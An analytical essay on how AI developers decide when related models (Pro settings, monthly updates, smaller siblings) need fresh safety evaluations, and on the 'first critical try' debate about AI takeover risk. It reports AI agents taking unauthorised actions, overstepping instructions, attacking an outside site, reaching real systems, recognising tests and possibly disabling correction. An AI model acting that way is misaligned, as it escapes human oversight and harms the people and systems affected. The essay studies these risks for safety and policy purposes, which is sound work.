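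The August models also kept their old names. GPT-5.6 Sol was the August version in ChatGPT but still the July version in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. OpenAI sensibly published a separate card and labelled each version by month. Without the labels, a reader could easily have applied the July results to the August model.

### When developers' own rules require an evaluation

Each large developer has written a framework that sets out when it will evaluate a model for the most severe risks. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers every frontier model the company plans to release. It also covers agents that substantially advance what AI can do, including important ones used only inside the company, and significant changes in how people can use an existing model. It covers incremental updates only if they bring unexpectedly large gains in ability.

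That last condition is slightly circular, because a developer has to measure a gain to find out that it is unexpectedly large. OpenAI handles this by running automated tests widely and keeping more resource-intensive studies for models that might cross one of the framework's two thresholds, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs strong safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development.

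OpenAI exempted GPT-6 Luna, a small model from September 2026, from separate testing for Critical biological ability. An appendix to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that Luna had scored below an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on every test for High ability, and that GPT-5.6 Sol had scored below the Critical threshold. OpenAI therefore tested Luna enough to place it below a model it had already studied, and then stated its reason for stopping, which is much better than exempting a model without explanation.

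OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 Instant cautiously, running its hacking tests at a very high level of reasoning although it deploys the model at a low level. The model still scored below GPT-5.5, but OpenAI treated it as High anyway. Testing a model at its strongest gives a developer some protection against underestimating it, but inferring Pro's ability from the ordinary model means extrapolating from a weaker model to a stronger one.

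The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework requires a risk assessment before the first external release of a new frontier model. Later versions of the model need another assessment if they have meaningful new capabilities or perform materially better. Anthropic replaced much of its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026 and now assesses its models together in a risk report every three to six months. If it releases a model significantly more capable than those in the latest report, it must publicly explain how the new model affects the report's analysis.

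Both companies used to set numerical thresholds for when to evaluate a model again. Google DeepMind's first framework, in 2024, aimed for an evaluation after every sixfold increase in effective computing power and every three months of fine-tuning progress. Anthropic's policy once called for a full assessment after a fourfold increase, or after six months of accumulated improvements from fine-tuning and similar methods. An outsider could in principle have checked whether a company followed such rules. Words such as "significantly" and "materially" are a better fit because computing power predicts specific abilities poorly, but the company that wants to release the model decides whether they apply.

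All these rules concern catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons. Neither GPT-4o's flattery nor Grok's posts would have triggered any of them. Developers also test for everyday harms, but their frameworks give much less guidance on when to repeat those tests.

OpenAI also has a rule for internal use. Before it allows Astra models into internal use, it now runs alignment evaluations that can block them, followed by a period of restricted use. OpenAI introduced this rule after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published in November, lists alignment testing and close monitoring among the company's measures for internal deployment.

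### Exemptions in law

The European Union's AI Act places duties on companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models. Companies can show compliance by following a code of practice published in July 2025, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed. The code requires a full risk assessment before a model goes on the market but reduces the later work for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The developer must have put the reference model through the full process or released it before the code appeared. The developer must also know the reference model well and have no reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

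The new model then has to meet three conditions for each risk:

1. The developer foresees no materially different way in which it could cause the harm.
2. It scores no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from minor gains that do not materially increase the risk.
3. The developer knows of no difference in the model's design, abilities, tendencies, uses or safeguards that could be expected to increase the risk.

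If a model qualifies for a risk, its developer does not need independent outside evaluators for that risk. If the model qualifies for every risk, the developer can also skip the six-monthly report updates that the code requires for a company's most capable models. The developer must still carry out its own evaluation.

Luna's exemption closely resembles the condition about benchmarks. A Pro model would be harder to exempt on that basis, since people pay for it because it scores higher. Even if the developer argues that Pro is a setting and not a separate model, the code also requires evaluators to bring out a model's full abilities and to match the way people will use it, so ignoring Pro's extra computing power seems hard to justify.

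Since January 2026, California law has required a developer that releases a new frontier model, or a substantially modified version of an old one, to publish a transparency report by the time of release. A large developer must include a summary of its assessment of catastrophic risks, but the law does not prescribe the tests. If the law had been in force in March 2025, a company in Google's position would have found it harder to publish three weeks late. It does less to limit the use of proxies, because the developer is the first to judge whether a modification is substantial.

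### From one model to its relative

Developers who skip an evaluation because they have tested a similar model rely on an argument with four premises:

- The evaluation of the first model covered the risks that matter and got them right.
- The developer knows every relevant difference between the two models.
- Those differences are too small to push the new model past a limit that the first one respected.
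- People will use the new model in similar conditions and with the same safeguards.

This argument is strongest when two systems share their weights. No extra training separates them, so the experiments in which a little extra training had wide effects do not apply. GPT-5.5 could have written anything that GPT-5.5 Pro writes in any one of its attempts. A determined user could also imitate Pro by asking GPT-5.5 the same question many times and keeping the best answer.

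Evaluators can partly allow for this by giving the ordinary model several attempts. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. A model with a 5 per cent chance per attempt has about a 56 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 16 attempts. In its hacking exercises for GPT-5.5, OpenAI counted a success in any of 12 attempts, so the result is already some evidence about a system that makes many attempts. The formula gives Pro's success rate only if Pro always recognises the right answer among its attempts. Recognising it is easier in a hacking exercise, where the answer either works or does not, than when giving advice on a laboratory experiment.

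The time and computing power that full evaluations take are also a serious argument for not requiring one for every change. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of graphics-processor time to search automatically for ways around its safeguards, which would take one processor about 80 years. Repeating that for every setting and minor update would leave less processor time for testing models that differ more. Outside experts also have limited time. Some changes, moreover, repair a product already in use. Few people would have wanted OpenAI to wait weeks for a full evaluation before withdrawing its GPT-4o update, or xAI to do so before removing the faulty instructions.

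The first evaluation deserves more scrutiny when several releases depend on it, because a mistake in it then affects them all. In *GPT 5.5*, Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, had little confidence that OpenAI's tests would have detected new alignment problems or dangerous capabilities. He thought GPT-5.5 was probably far enough from danger anyway, mainly because of how people were reacting to it. Sometimes even the first evaluation relies partly on tests of a similar model. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, tested two unfinished versions of GPT-5.5 that differed slightly from the one OpenAI released, and planned to repeat its tests on the final version.

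Knowing every relevant difference is fairly easy for a Pro model and much harder for a sibling with its own weights. The three GPT-6 models are a good example. In one test, OpenAI let each model come across a message board where other agents seemed to be inviting it to do something unauthorised. The results cover only the attempts in which the model found the board:

| Model | Tried to communicate | Took the unauthorised action |
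|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 84% | 52% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 27% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 26% | 11% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0% | 0% |

GPT-6 Sol took such actions about one time in nine, even though it tried to communicate about as often as Astra. OpenAI found this by testing Sol separately. Someone who had tested only Astra might have concluded that GPT-6 models do not take such actions.

A less capable model in the same family is not necessarily safer. In OpenAI's test of whether the GPT-5.6 models could finish a job without overwriting a user's changes, Sol scored 83 per cent for avoiding damage, Terra 81 per cent, and Luna, the smallest, 73 per cent. A weak model probably cannot carry out a difficult attack, but it may still delete somebody's files. In the same card, OpenAI used real conversations to forecast how often Sol would produce forbidden content, but made no such forecast for Terra or Luna.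 It relied instead on other tests of forbidden content, in which they did about as well as Sol except on gore, where both did worse.

How much the differences matter depends on how close the first model came to the limit. Luna was exempted from Critical testing on the assumption that a model with lower scores on the High tests will also score lower on the Critical ones. This is not always true. GPT-6 Astra is more capable overall than GPT-5.6 Sol, yet Sol came closer to the threshold on one of the four Critical tests and was practically level with Astra on another. But none of the tested models reached the threshold on any of the four, so Luna would probably have stayed below it even if the order had changed somewhat. On practical laboratory knowledge, by contrast, the ordinary GPT-5.5 was close enough to the baseline for GPT-5.5 Pro's extra computing power to change the result.

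A model can be used in new conditions without any change to its weights. OpenAI's personal agents, called dots, run on GPT-6 Astra but work for long periods on one task after another. OpenAI relied on Astra's test results for the dots' biological and hacking abilities but ran new tests of their behaviour. When it raised the number of tasks between the first and the last from five to ten, the share of runs in which the dot moderately overstepped its instructions rose from 8.6 to 19.7 per cent. It found no severe breaches. In other tests, longer working times made little difference. Without rerunning some of the tests, nobody could have known which results would carry over.

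OpenAI now takes roughly this approach to related models. The approach is reasonable, but it is much weaker when the company does not publish which tests it repeated and why it thought the others were unnecessary.

### Stating the confidence behind an exemption

The phrase "strong proxies" expresses confidence without quantifying it. A developer could be more precise by writing a safety case for the exemption that sets out each premise and its evidence separately. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) examines how much confidence such a case can support. It uses a published template for arguing that deploying a model "does not pose unacceptable cyber risk" because the model lacks the ability to do serious harm.

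The method, Assurance 2.0, comes from Bloomfield and Rushby. An assessor breaks the claim into smaller ones, checks that the reasoning is valid, and looks for defeaters (specific reasons to doubt part of the argument). The assessor gives each part a probability and combines them by multiplying the probabilities, which assumes the parts are independent, or by adding up the doubts, which doesn't require that assumption.

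Barrett and colleagues tried both methods on a seven-part fragment of the case. To reach 95 per cent confidence in the whole, they needed about 99.3 per cent in each part. Multiplying seven confidences of 0.993 gives about 0.952, and adding seven doubts of 0.7 per cent gives 4.9 per cent. If the assessor were only 95 per cent sure of each part, confidence in the whole would fall to about 70 per cent. They suspect that such high confidence in each part would be very hard to reach, especially for predictions, and a complete safety case has many more parts.

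An exemption based on a related model's evaluation relies on fewer assumptions, but small doubts about each still add up. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer wants to release a Pro version on the strength of the ordinary model's results. It is 99 per cent sure that it knows every difference between the two, 97 per cent sure that the original evaluation was sound, 95 per cent sure that people will use Pro in similar conditions, and 90 per cent sure that the extra computing power will not push Pro past a limit. Multiplying these figures gives about 82 per cent confidence that all four assumptions hold. Adding the doubts instead gives 19 per cent, which leaves 81 per cent confidence.

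The developer can use the weakest premise to decide what to test. If it runs Pro on the few tests where the ordinary model came close to a limit, and its confidence in that premise rises from 90 to 98 per cent, its confidence in the whole argument rises to about 89 per cent. Checking the list of differences again could add at most one percentage point. Barrett and colleagues similarly recommend choosing which defeaters to investigate by how much each could damage the argument, how likely it is to be right and how much work it would take to resolve.

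The model may be harmless even if the argument fails, so an 11 per cent doubt about the argument does not mean an 11 per cent chance of disaster. Barrett and colleagues compare this with the difference between a weather forecaster's prediction of sun and the forecaster's record of being right 19 times out of 20. A developer can also make a more modest claim with more confidence, for example that Pro is unlikely to cause losses above a certain sum, instead of claiming that it adds no risk.

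The numbers would be judgements, and a company that wants to release a model has a reason to choose high ones. Barrett and colleagues tried using several language models as a panel of experts to estimate the probabilities, which lets other people repeat the exercise. But repeating an estimate does not make it accurate, and language models may share blind spots. The paper's other suggestion, that people outside the company should try to find flaws in the safety case, seems more likely to prevent inflated numbers.

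There is also no agreement on how much confidence is enough. Aircraft and car makers have standards that require more checking for more severe risks, and Barrett and colleagues point out that frontier AI has none. They note that their results apply to arguments in which every part must hold, and that separate lines of evidence for the same claim might give more confidence. For example, a developer could support an exemption for Pro with the ordinary model's results over many attempts and a short direct test of Pro.

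Even without numbers, a developer could publish a single page listing the model it tested, how that model differs from the one it released, the tests it repeated, and the closest the tested model came to a limit. The developer could also name a result that would cancel the exemption, such as a high score in an outside test.

### Auditors and approval

Outside scrutiny of these decisions has begun to increase. On 16 November 2026 OpenAI announced that four organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would assess its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring from inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. Assessors who can talk to employees could learn whether anyone tested a model like GPT-5.4 Pro before release, something no outsider could find out in March.

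Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have also agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The commitment comes from a voluntary accord the six companies signed with President Trump in September. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by the end of January 2027. An auditor could check whether a company followed its own framework when it exempted a model, but if the framework's only test is whether a change is significant, the auditor may have little to check the exemption against.

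The MONITOR Act, a bill from Senator Adam Schiff, would go further by requiring approval before a company releases an advanced model. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes it as one of three major proposals in Congress, none of which had become law by 4 December. Under such a law, a company would have to persuade a regulator, not just itself, that a new model was safe enough. The law's effect would depend heavily on what counts as a new model. If Pro settings, monthly updates and new instructions all needed approval, the regulator would have far more cases than it could examine, and urgent fixes might have to wait. If none did, a company could get approval for an ordinary model and then sell a stronger setting that the regulator had not assessed.

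## Can something new be made to work the first time?

OpenAI began to withdraw its flattering GPT-4o update three days after releasing it. Most mistakes with AI models have been fixed in roughly that way, when somebody noticed the problem and the developer tried again. Some AI safety writers hold that a sufficiently powerful AI will have to be safe on its first real use, because nobody will be able to undo a failure. People in this debate cite the Hiroshima bomb as an example of something new that worked the first time.

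### What a first critical try is

These writers call that first real use the "first critical try". A comment on Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026) defines "critical" and "first" separately. A try is critical if failure would be unacceptable, as being conquered was for France in 1940. It is a first try to the degree that it differs in important ways from everything people have tried before. Sending the first rocket into orbit is very much a first try, while sending new astronauts up in a type of capsule that has made the trip safely ten times is hardly one.

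Joe Carlsmith's *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* (2024) makes the idea more precise for AI. Carlsmith looks for the first point at which an AI, alone or with other AIs, could take over the world if it tried. From that point on, people can no longer rely on the AI being too weak and are safe only if it chooses not to take over. The full claim is that such a point will come, that a failure there would be permanent, and that every earlier test will have involved AIs that could not have taken over.

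A critical try can carry little risk. Carlsmith's example is a sip from a new bottle of water. If the water contained a deadly poison, the drinker couldn't learn from the mistake, but it almost certainly doesn't, so nobody worries. Calling a try critical therefore doesn't settle how likely it is to fail, which is what people mostly disagree about.

Another commenter on Yudkowsky's essay wondered whether the phrase adds anything, since nobody recovers from extinction of any kind. One reply gave the example of an asteroid heading for Earth. If a mission to deflect it fails, people may have time to send another, so a single mission need not be critical even though there is a deadline. A critical try is itself likely to prevent any further tries, as releasing a hostile superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people) would be.

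Carlsmith thinks people may be able to avoid some critical tries by keeping the rest of the world strong enough that no single AI could take over. He expects it to be harder to keep a group of AIs from being able to take over together, because much of the defence against one AI will probably come from other AIs.

### Learning something and learning enough

This claim is easily confused with a much stronger one, that nobody can learn anything useful before the critical try. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano accused Yudkowsky of often switching between the two. Christiano accepts the first claim but rejects the second, because researchers can experiment on simplified versions of alignment failures and learn from the results. He also expects developers to keep training AI as its abilities gradually grow, so it never has to make one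 drastic jump from low intelligence to high. In his view, the harder problem is institutional. Companies can build valuable products without solving alignment, so ordinary failures may not force them to solve it in time.

Yudkowsky denies ever having thought that theory could replace experiments. He doubts that people can learn enough from them, and gives three historical examples:

- NASA built its Viking 1 lander on Mars to accept new software by radio. In 1982 an update meant to help the battery overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so no later update could get through. The mistake had disabled the means of correcting mistakes.
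- NASA lost contact with Mars Observer in 1993, three days before the probe was due to enter orbit. Fuel vapours had probably leaked past a valve during eleven months in space and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA understood the physics and had tested the probe, but no test on Earth reproduced those eleven months.
- France fortified its borders in the 1930s using the lessons of the First World War. In 1940 Germany attacked through the Ardennes forest, which French commanders had expected to slow an invasion, and France could not go back and build the line differently.

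He thinks the change from AIs that cannot kill everyone to AIs that can will be much larger than the change from NASA's test chambers to space. Lending a man ten dollars does not show whether he can be trusted with a billion, because he can work out that ten dollars is not worth stealing.

The physicist and AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes pointed out in the comments that Germany also had only one try, and its plan worked. So having only one try does not by itself make success unlikely. Byrnes thinks the odds depend on how far the real situation differs from the safe tests and on how hard the problem is. He largely agrees with Yudkowsky that AI is a hard case on both counts.

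Cubesats are very small satellites, often built by universities and small companies. A former aerospace engineer said that until about 2009, around half of them failed on arrival in space or within days, and that the rate has since fallen to about a fifth. This is partly because newcomers can buy components that have flown before, so less of a team's first satellite is untried.

Sam Marks, who co-wrote *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, thinks the risk at each level of AI ability depends heavily on what people do beforehand with weaker AIs. People can do safety research, strengthen the world's defences and get the weaker AIs to help with both. Yudkowsky expects much less from this preparation, and Marks reasonably complains that the essay contains no argument about how much such preparation will achieve.

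Yudkowsky's pessimism in his earlier list of reasons for it, *AGI Ruin* (2022), depends heavily on the lack of further tries. He wrote that none of the difficulties would be impossible for human science, given a century and unlimited retries. One of his examples is the activation function, a small part of a neural network. For decades researchers mostly used complicated ones that worked badly, until they discovered that an extremely simple one, which replaces negative numbers with zero, worked much better. Engineers often reach a simple, trustworthy design only after years of trial and error, so the argument from simplicity may be hardest to make for the first version of something.

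There may also be several critical tries, because each generation of AI is likely to help build the next. The commenter who defined the term would give people about a two in three chance of getting a single try right if the only other problem were their usual optimism about their own projects. The chance of getting two independent tries right would then be about 44 per cent.

In a longer series of tries, the chance of surviving them all depends on how fast the risk falls. If the chance of failure is 1/2 on the first try, 1/3 on the second, 1/4 on the third and so on, the chance of getting through n tries is 1/(n + 1), which is about 9 per cent for ten tries and keeps falling towards zero. If the chances of failure are the squares of those fractions (1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on), the chance of getting through every try stays above one half, however many there are. Marks and the other commenter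 both expect the series to end, either in catastrophe or with AIs that can handle the problem from then on.

### A ball, a ramp and a cup

The Hiroshima bomb came up in a discussion of how to practise getting things right the first time. *Lessons On How To Get Things Right On The First Try* (johnswentworth and Lorell, 2023) describes a workshop in which participants predict where a metal ball will land after it rolls down a toy-car ramp and off a table, then place a cup there. They can measure anything and try out parts of the run, but they get only one complete run.

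One participant calculates the ball's speed from the height of the ramp, allowing for the ball's rotation. She notices that the ramp bends but ignores this because it is hard to calculate, and the ball misses the cup. Another participant films the ball falling and checks that it follows the standard equations. He then films it rolling to the bottom of the ramp and measures its speed from the video, so he doesn't need to know how the bending affects it. His ball goes into the cup and knocks it over, which counts as a success.

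According to the organiser, only about 5 to 15 per cent of attempts succeed, and half of those successes are mostly luck. Around half of the people who measure the ball's speed from a video succeed, though he had seen only about four such cases. These rates are low for a school physics problem. The participants know the law that governs the ball, but their ramp is not rigid like the one in the textbook. The makers of the plutonium gun had a similar problem, because their metal was not what their design assumed.

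A reader objected that rolling the ball to the bottom of the ramp felt like cheating, because it is so much of the complete run. When asked, the organiser had said that the exercise seemed much harder without it. This may be the most worrying part of the comparison with AI, because the most informative partial test may also be the one that comes closest to the danger.

### Hiroshima as an example

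In the comments, one of the post's two writers said that the Manhattan Project's bomb had apparently worked on its first full live test. A reader replied that this had happened twice, counting both Trinity and Hiroshima.

Little Boy is a good example of the successful participant's method. Los Alamos had tested the machinery, measured the uranium and compared its calculations with experiments, so it relied on theory only for the last step. The bomb supports the view that people can make a complete system work the first time if they have tested the parts and understand how they combine. Hardly anyone in the debate denies this. The bomb is much weaker evidence about a system whose makers have neither tested parts nor an understanding of how they combine.

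The bombing was also not a critical try for its planners, because they expected to have more bombs within weeks. A dud would have been a serious loss, but they needed only good odds of success.

Trinity is in some ways the more impressive success, because implosion was intricate and the scientists seriously doubted it would work. But they tested it in a desert, where a failure would do little harm, and had already tried a copy without plutonium. One reader thought that even after such a rehearsal, the chance of failure would be at least 10 per cent, and that improving the odds would require building and testing several hundred devices.

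Some predictions about nuclear weapons have also been wrong. Another reader noted that the physicists who correctly calculated that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere also made the first calculations behind Castle Bravo, at the same meeting. The Castle Bravo calculations were wrong, and it was by chance that the mistake was there rather than in the atmosphere calculation, where it would not have been survivable.

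Whether a risk is acceptable depends on who bears it. *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research* (2025), from MIRI, the institute Yudkowsky co-founded, puts NASA's limit on the chance of killing the crew at 1 in 270 per mission. The actual failure rate of crewed launches is closer to 1 per cent. Astronauts know this and choose to go. A 1 per cent chance of AI killing eight billion people, most of whom had no say, amounts to 80 million expected deaths.

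### Engineering without a specification

In *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*, Byrnes describes how engineers succeed when they cannot try again. Colleagues at his former company built things like missile guidance systems and a sensor for the Parker Solar Probe, a NASA spacecraft that flies through the Sun's outer atmosphere. Engineers on these projects know exactly what a device must do in every situation that matters. They understand the device well enough to have strong reasons to expect it to do that, and they check their understanding quantitatively against a wide variety of safe tests.

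The comparison can reveal a problem even when the device passes. Suppose engineers predict that an instrument will reach 60 degrees in a heat test, and it reaches 80. The instrument passes because its limit is 100, but the engineers have learned that they do not fully understand how it heats up. If they had only checked whether it passed, they would have launched it without discovering their mistake.

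The solar probe's engineers could test for heat and radiation on Earth, but the first time their sensor entered the Sun's atmosphere, it had to work. Byrnes thinks the same will be true when AIs are spreading around the world on their own, are inventing new technologies and could make their power permanent. People can run safe tests beforehand, but none will quite match those conditions.

Byrnes sees a difficulty with the specification, which is also the first premise of the argument from simplicity. A sensor's specification might require a reading every few milliseconds, with limits on noise and drift. Byrnes imagines an artificial general intelligence, or AGI, that can do whatever a capable person can, and whose owner wants it to build a company as Jeff Bezos did. In 1994 nobody could have given Bezos detailed instructions for running a modern cloud-computing business, because nobody had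 thought of one. The AGI would be valuable because it could work out things its owner could not specify.

Byrnes was partly answering Joshua Achiam of OpenAI, who had suggested writing a specification of some 300 pages. AI companies already write long documents about how a model should respond to questions about topics such as weapons or medicine, and one commenter noted that these documents get longer as models improve. The specification could perhaps cover only what the AI must not do, such as break the law. Byrnes replies that nobody knows how to build an AI they understand well enough to be sure it will obey even those limits. He suspects that a useful specification would describe the AI's motives more than its actions, but says he does not know how to write one.

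A commenter objected that Byrnes was asking too much. Engineers can make vehicles safer without predicting all their effects on society, and AI developers could aim for, say, 99.99 per cent success on certain narrow tasks in a single response. Byrnes answered that a car might be 99.99 per cent reliable on a warm, dry indoor track but only 10 per cent reliable, or even zero, at high speed in cold rain. Engineers who cannot test the car in the rain need to understand it well enough to predict how it will behave there.

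The commenter's approach suits a model that sorts invoices, which always works under controlled conditions. It helps less with an agent that takes on new kinds of work. Such an agent also takes many steps, so even a tiny chance of a mistake at each one adds up.

Troynikov instead argued that even if engineers cannot predict what the AGI will do, they can build a switch, disconnected from any network, that cuts the power to its data centre. The switch is simple enough for ordinary reliability engineering, and he thinks people would also know when they were close to losing the ability to use it. The switch would very probably work, but it is harder to be confident that people would recognise the danger in time, or that the AI would still be running only in that building.

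### Fermi's reactor

Enrico Fermi had no complete reactor to learn from when he built the first one in Chicago in 1942. In *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, which accompanies their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares emphasise how few of the usual precautions the project took. Groves had ordered a building for the experiment outside the city, but construction fell behind. Arthur Compton, the physicist who hosted the project, did not ask the university's president for permission, because the president would have had to refuse. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the city was safe because Fermi understood the reaction, and that inspectors and rulebooks would not have helped people who did not understand it.

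A pile of uranium and graphite settles at a steady level of activity if it is below a certain size, but above that size the activity keeps growing. Someone who knew only that every smaller pile had settled would have expected the next one to settle too.

Fermi's theory also told him what to look for on the way. If each neutron leads on average to k new ones, and k is below one, a single neutron starts a chain that totals

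1 + k + k² + … = 1/(1 − k)

That is 10 neutrons if k is 0.9 and 100 if k is 0.99, so the activity rises ever more steeply as k approaches one. Fermi's team measured the activity as the pile grew and could estimate how much more to add before the reaction sustained itself. On the last day, an assistant pulled out the control rod in stages, and Fermi predicted the instrument readings.

Fermi stopped just past the threshold, with k about 0.06 per cent above one. The reaction would have become too fast to control at about 0.65 per cent, so he used less than a tenth of the margin. The small steps also gave him some protection if the theory was wrong about the early layers, because the measurements would probably have shown the error while the pile was still harmless.

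### Small steps towards powerful AI

The designers at Los Alamos could not set off the Hiroshima bomb a little at a time, so they tested its parts and relied on theory for the rest. The riskiest course is to go straight to using a complete system in conditions that neither tests nor theory cover.

People can also take small steps without much theory. The Wright brothers found that the published data on wings were unreliable, so they built a wind tunnel to make their own measurements. They spent years learning to control gliders before they added an engine. They sometimes flew the gliders like kites from the ground, and they practised over soft sand, so they were likely to survive most of their mistakes.

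AI development looks most like this. Companies release new models every few months, the models improve gradually, and people have learned from failures that were serious but not permanent. For example, Anthropic changed how it isolates its tests after its models reached real organisations' systems. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* makes this approach a strategy, arguing that developers should give top priority to safeguards that let them catch and correct a misaligned model, even if they cannot solve alignment beforehand. If this works, less will depend on getting the first powerful model right. But a fault can also disable the means of correction, as happened with Viking 1, and an AI might disable them on purpose.

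Small steps reduce the danger only if people can detect it growing. Byrnes gives the example of someone who fears that a nuclear weapon of a certain size would ignite the atmosphere. Testing one a tenth as powerful and then one a fifth as powerful would not help, because each could explode without igniting the atmosphere or giving any warning about the next. Fermi's pile did give warning signs, and he could use his theory to interpret them.

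AI developers have some warning signs, such as how often a model misbehaves in tests and how good it is at breaking into computers, but they have no theory of what level of either would mean that a takeover was close. The signs may also disappear when they matter most, because a capable model can recognise a test. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay compares this to spacecraft software that nobody can read, with a hidden setting that is always 1 in tests and 0 when astronauts are on board.

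Fermi also decided how far to move the rod. AI companies have less control over the size of their steps. In 2026, for example, OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall about seven times as fast as before. The companies are also competing, and the same commenter doubts that any of them would pause for a year before a dangerous step, or willingly pause for even a month.

AI companies control how much they let a model do. A company that puts an AI in charge of its research takes a large step even if it used the same model the day before. It could instead extend the model's permissions one at a time and, before each change, write down what it expects to see, as Fermi did with the control rod.
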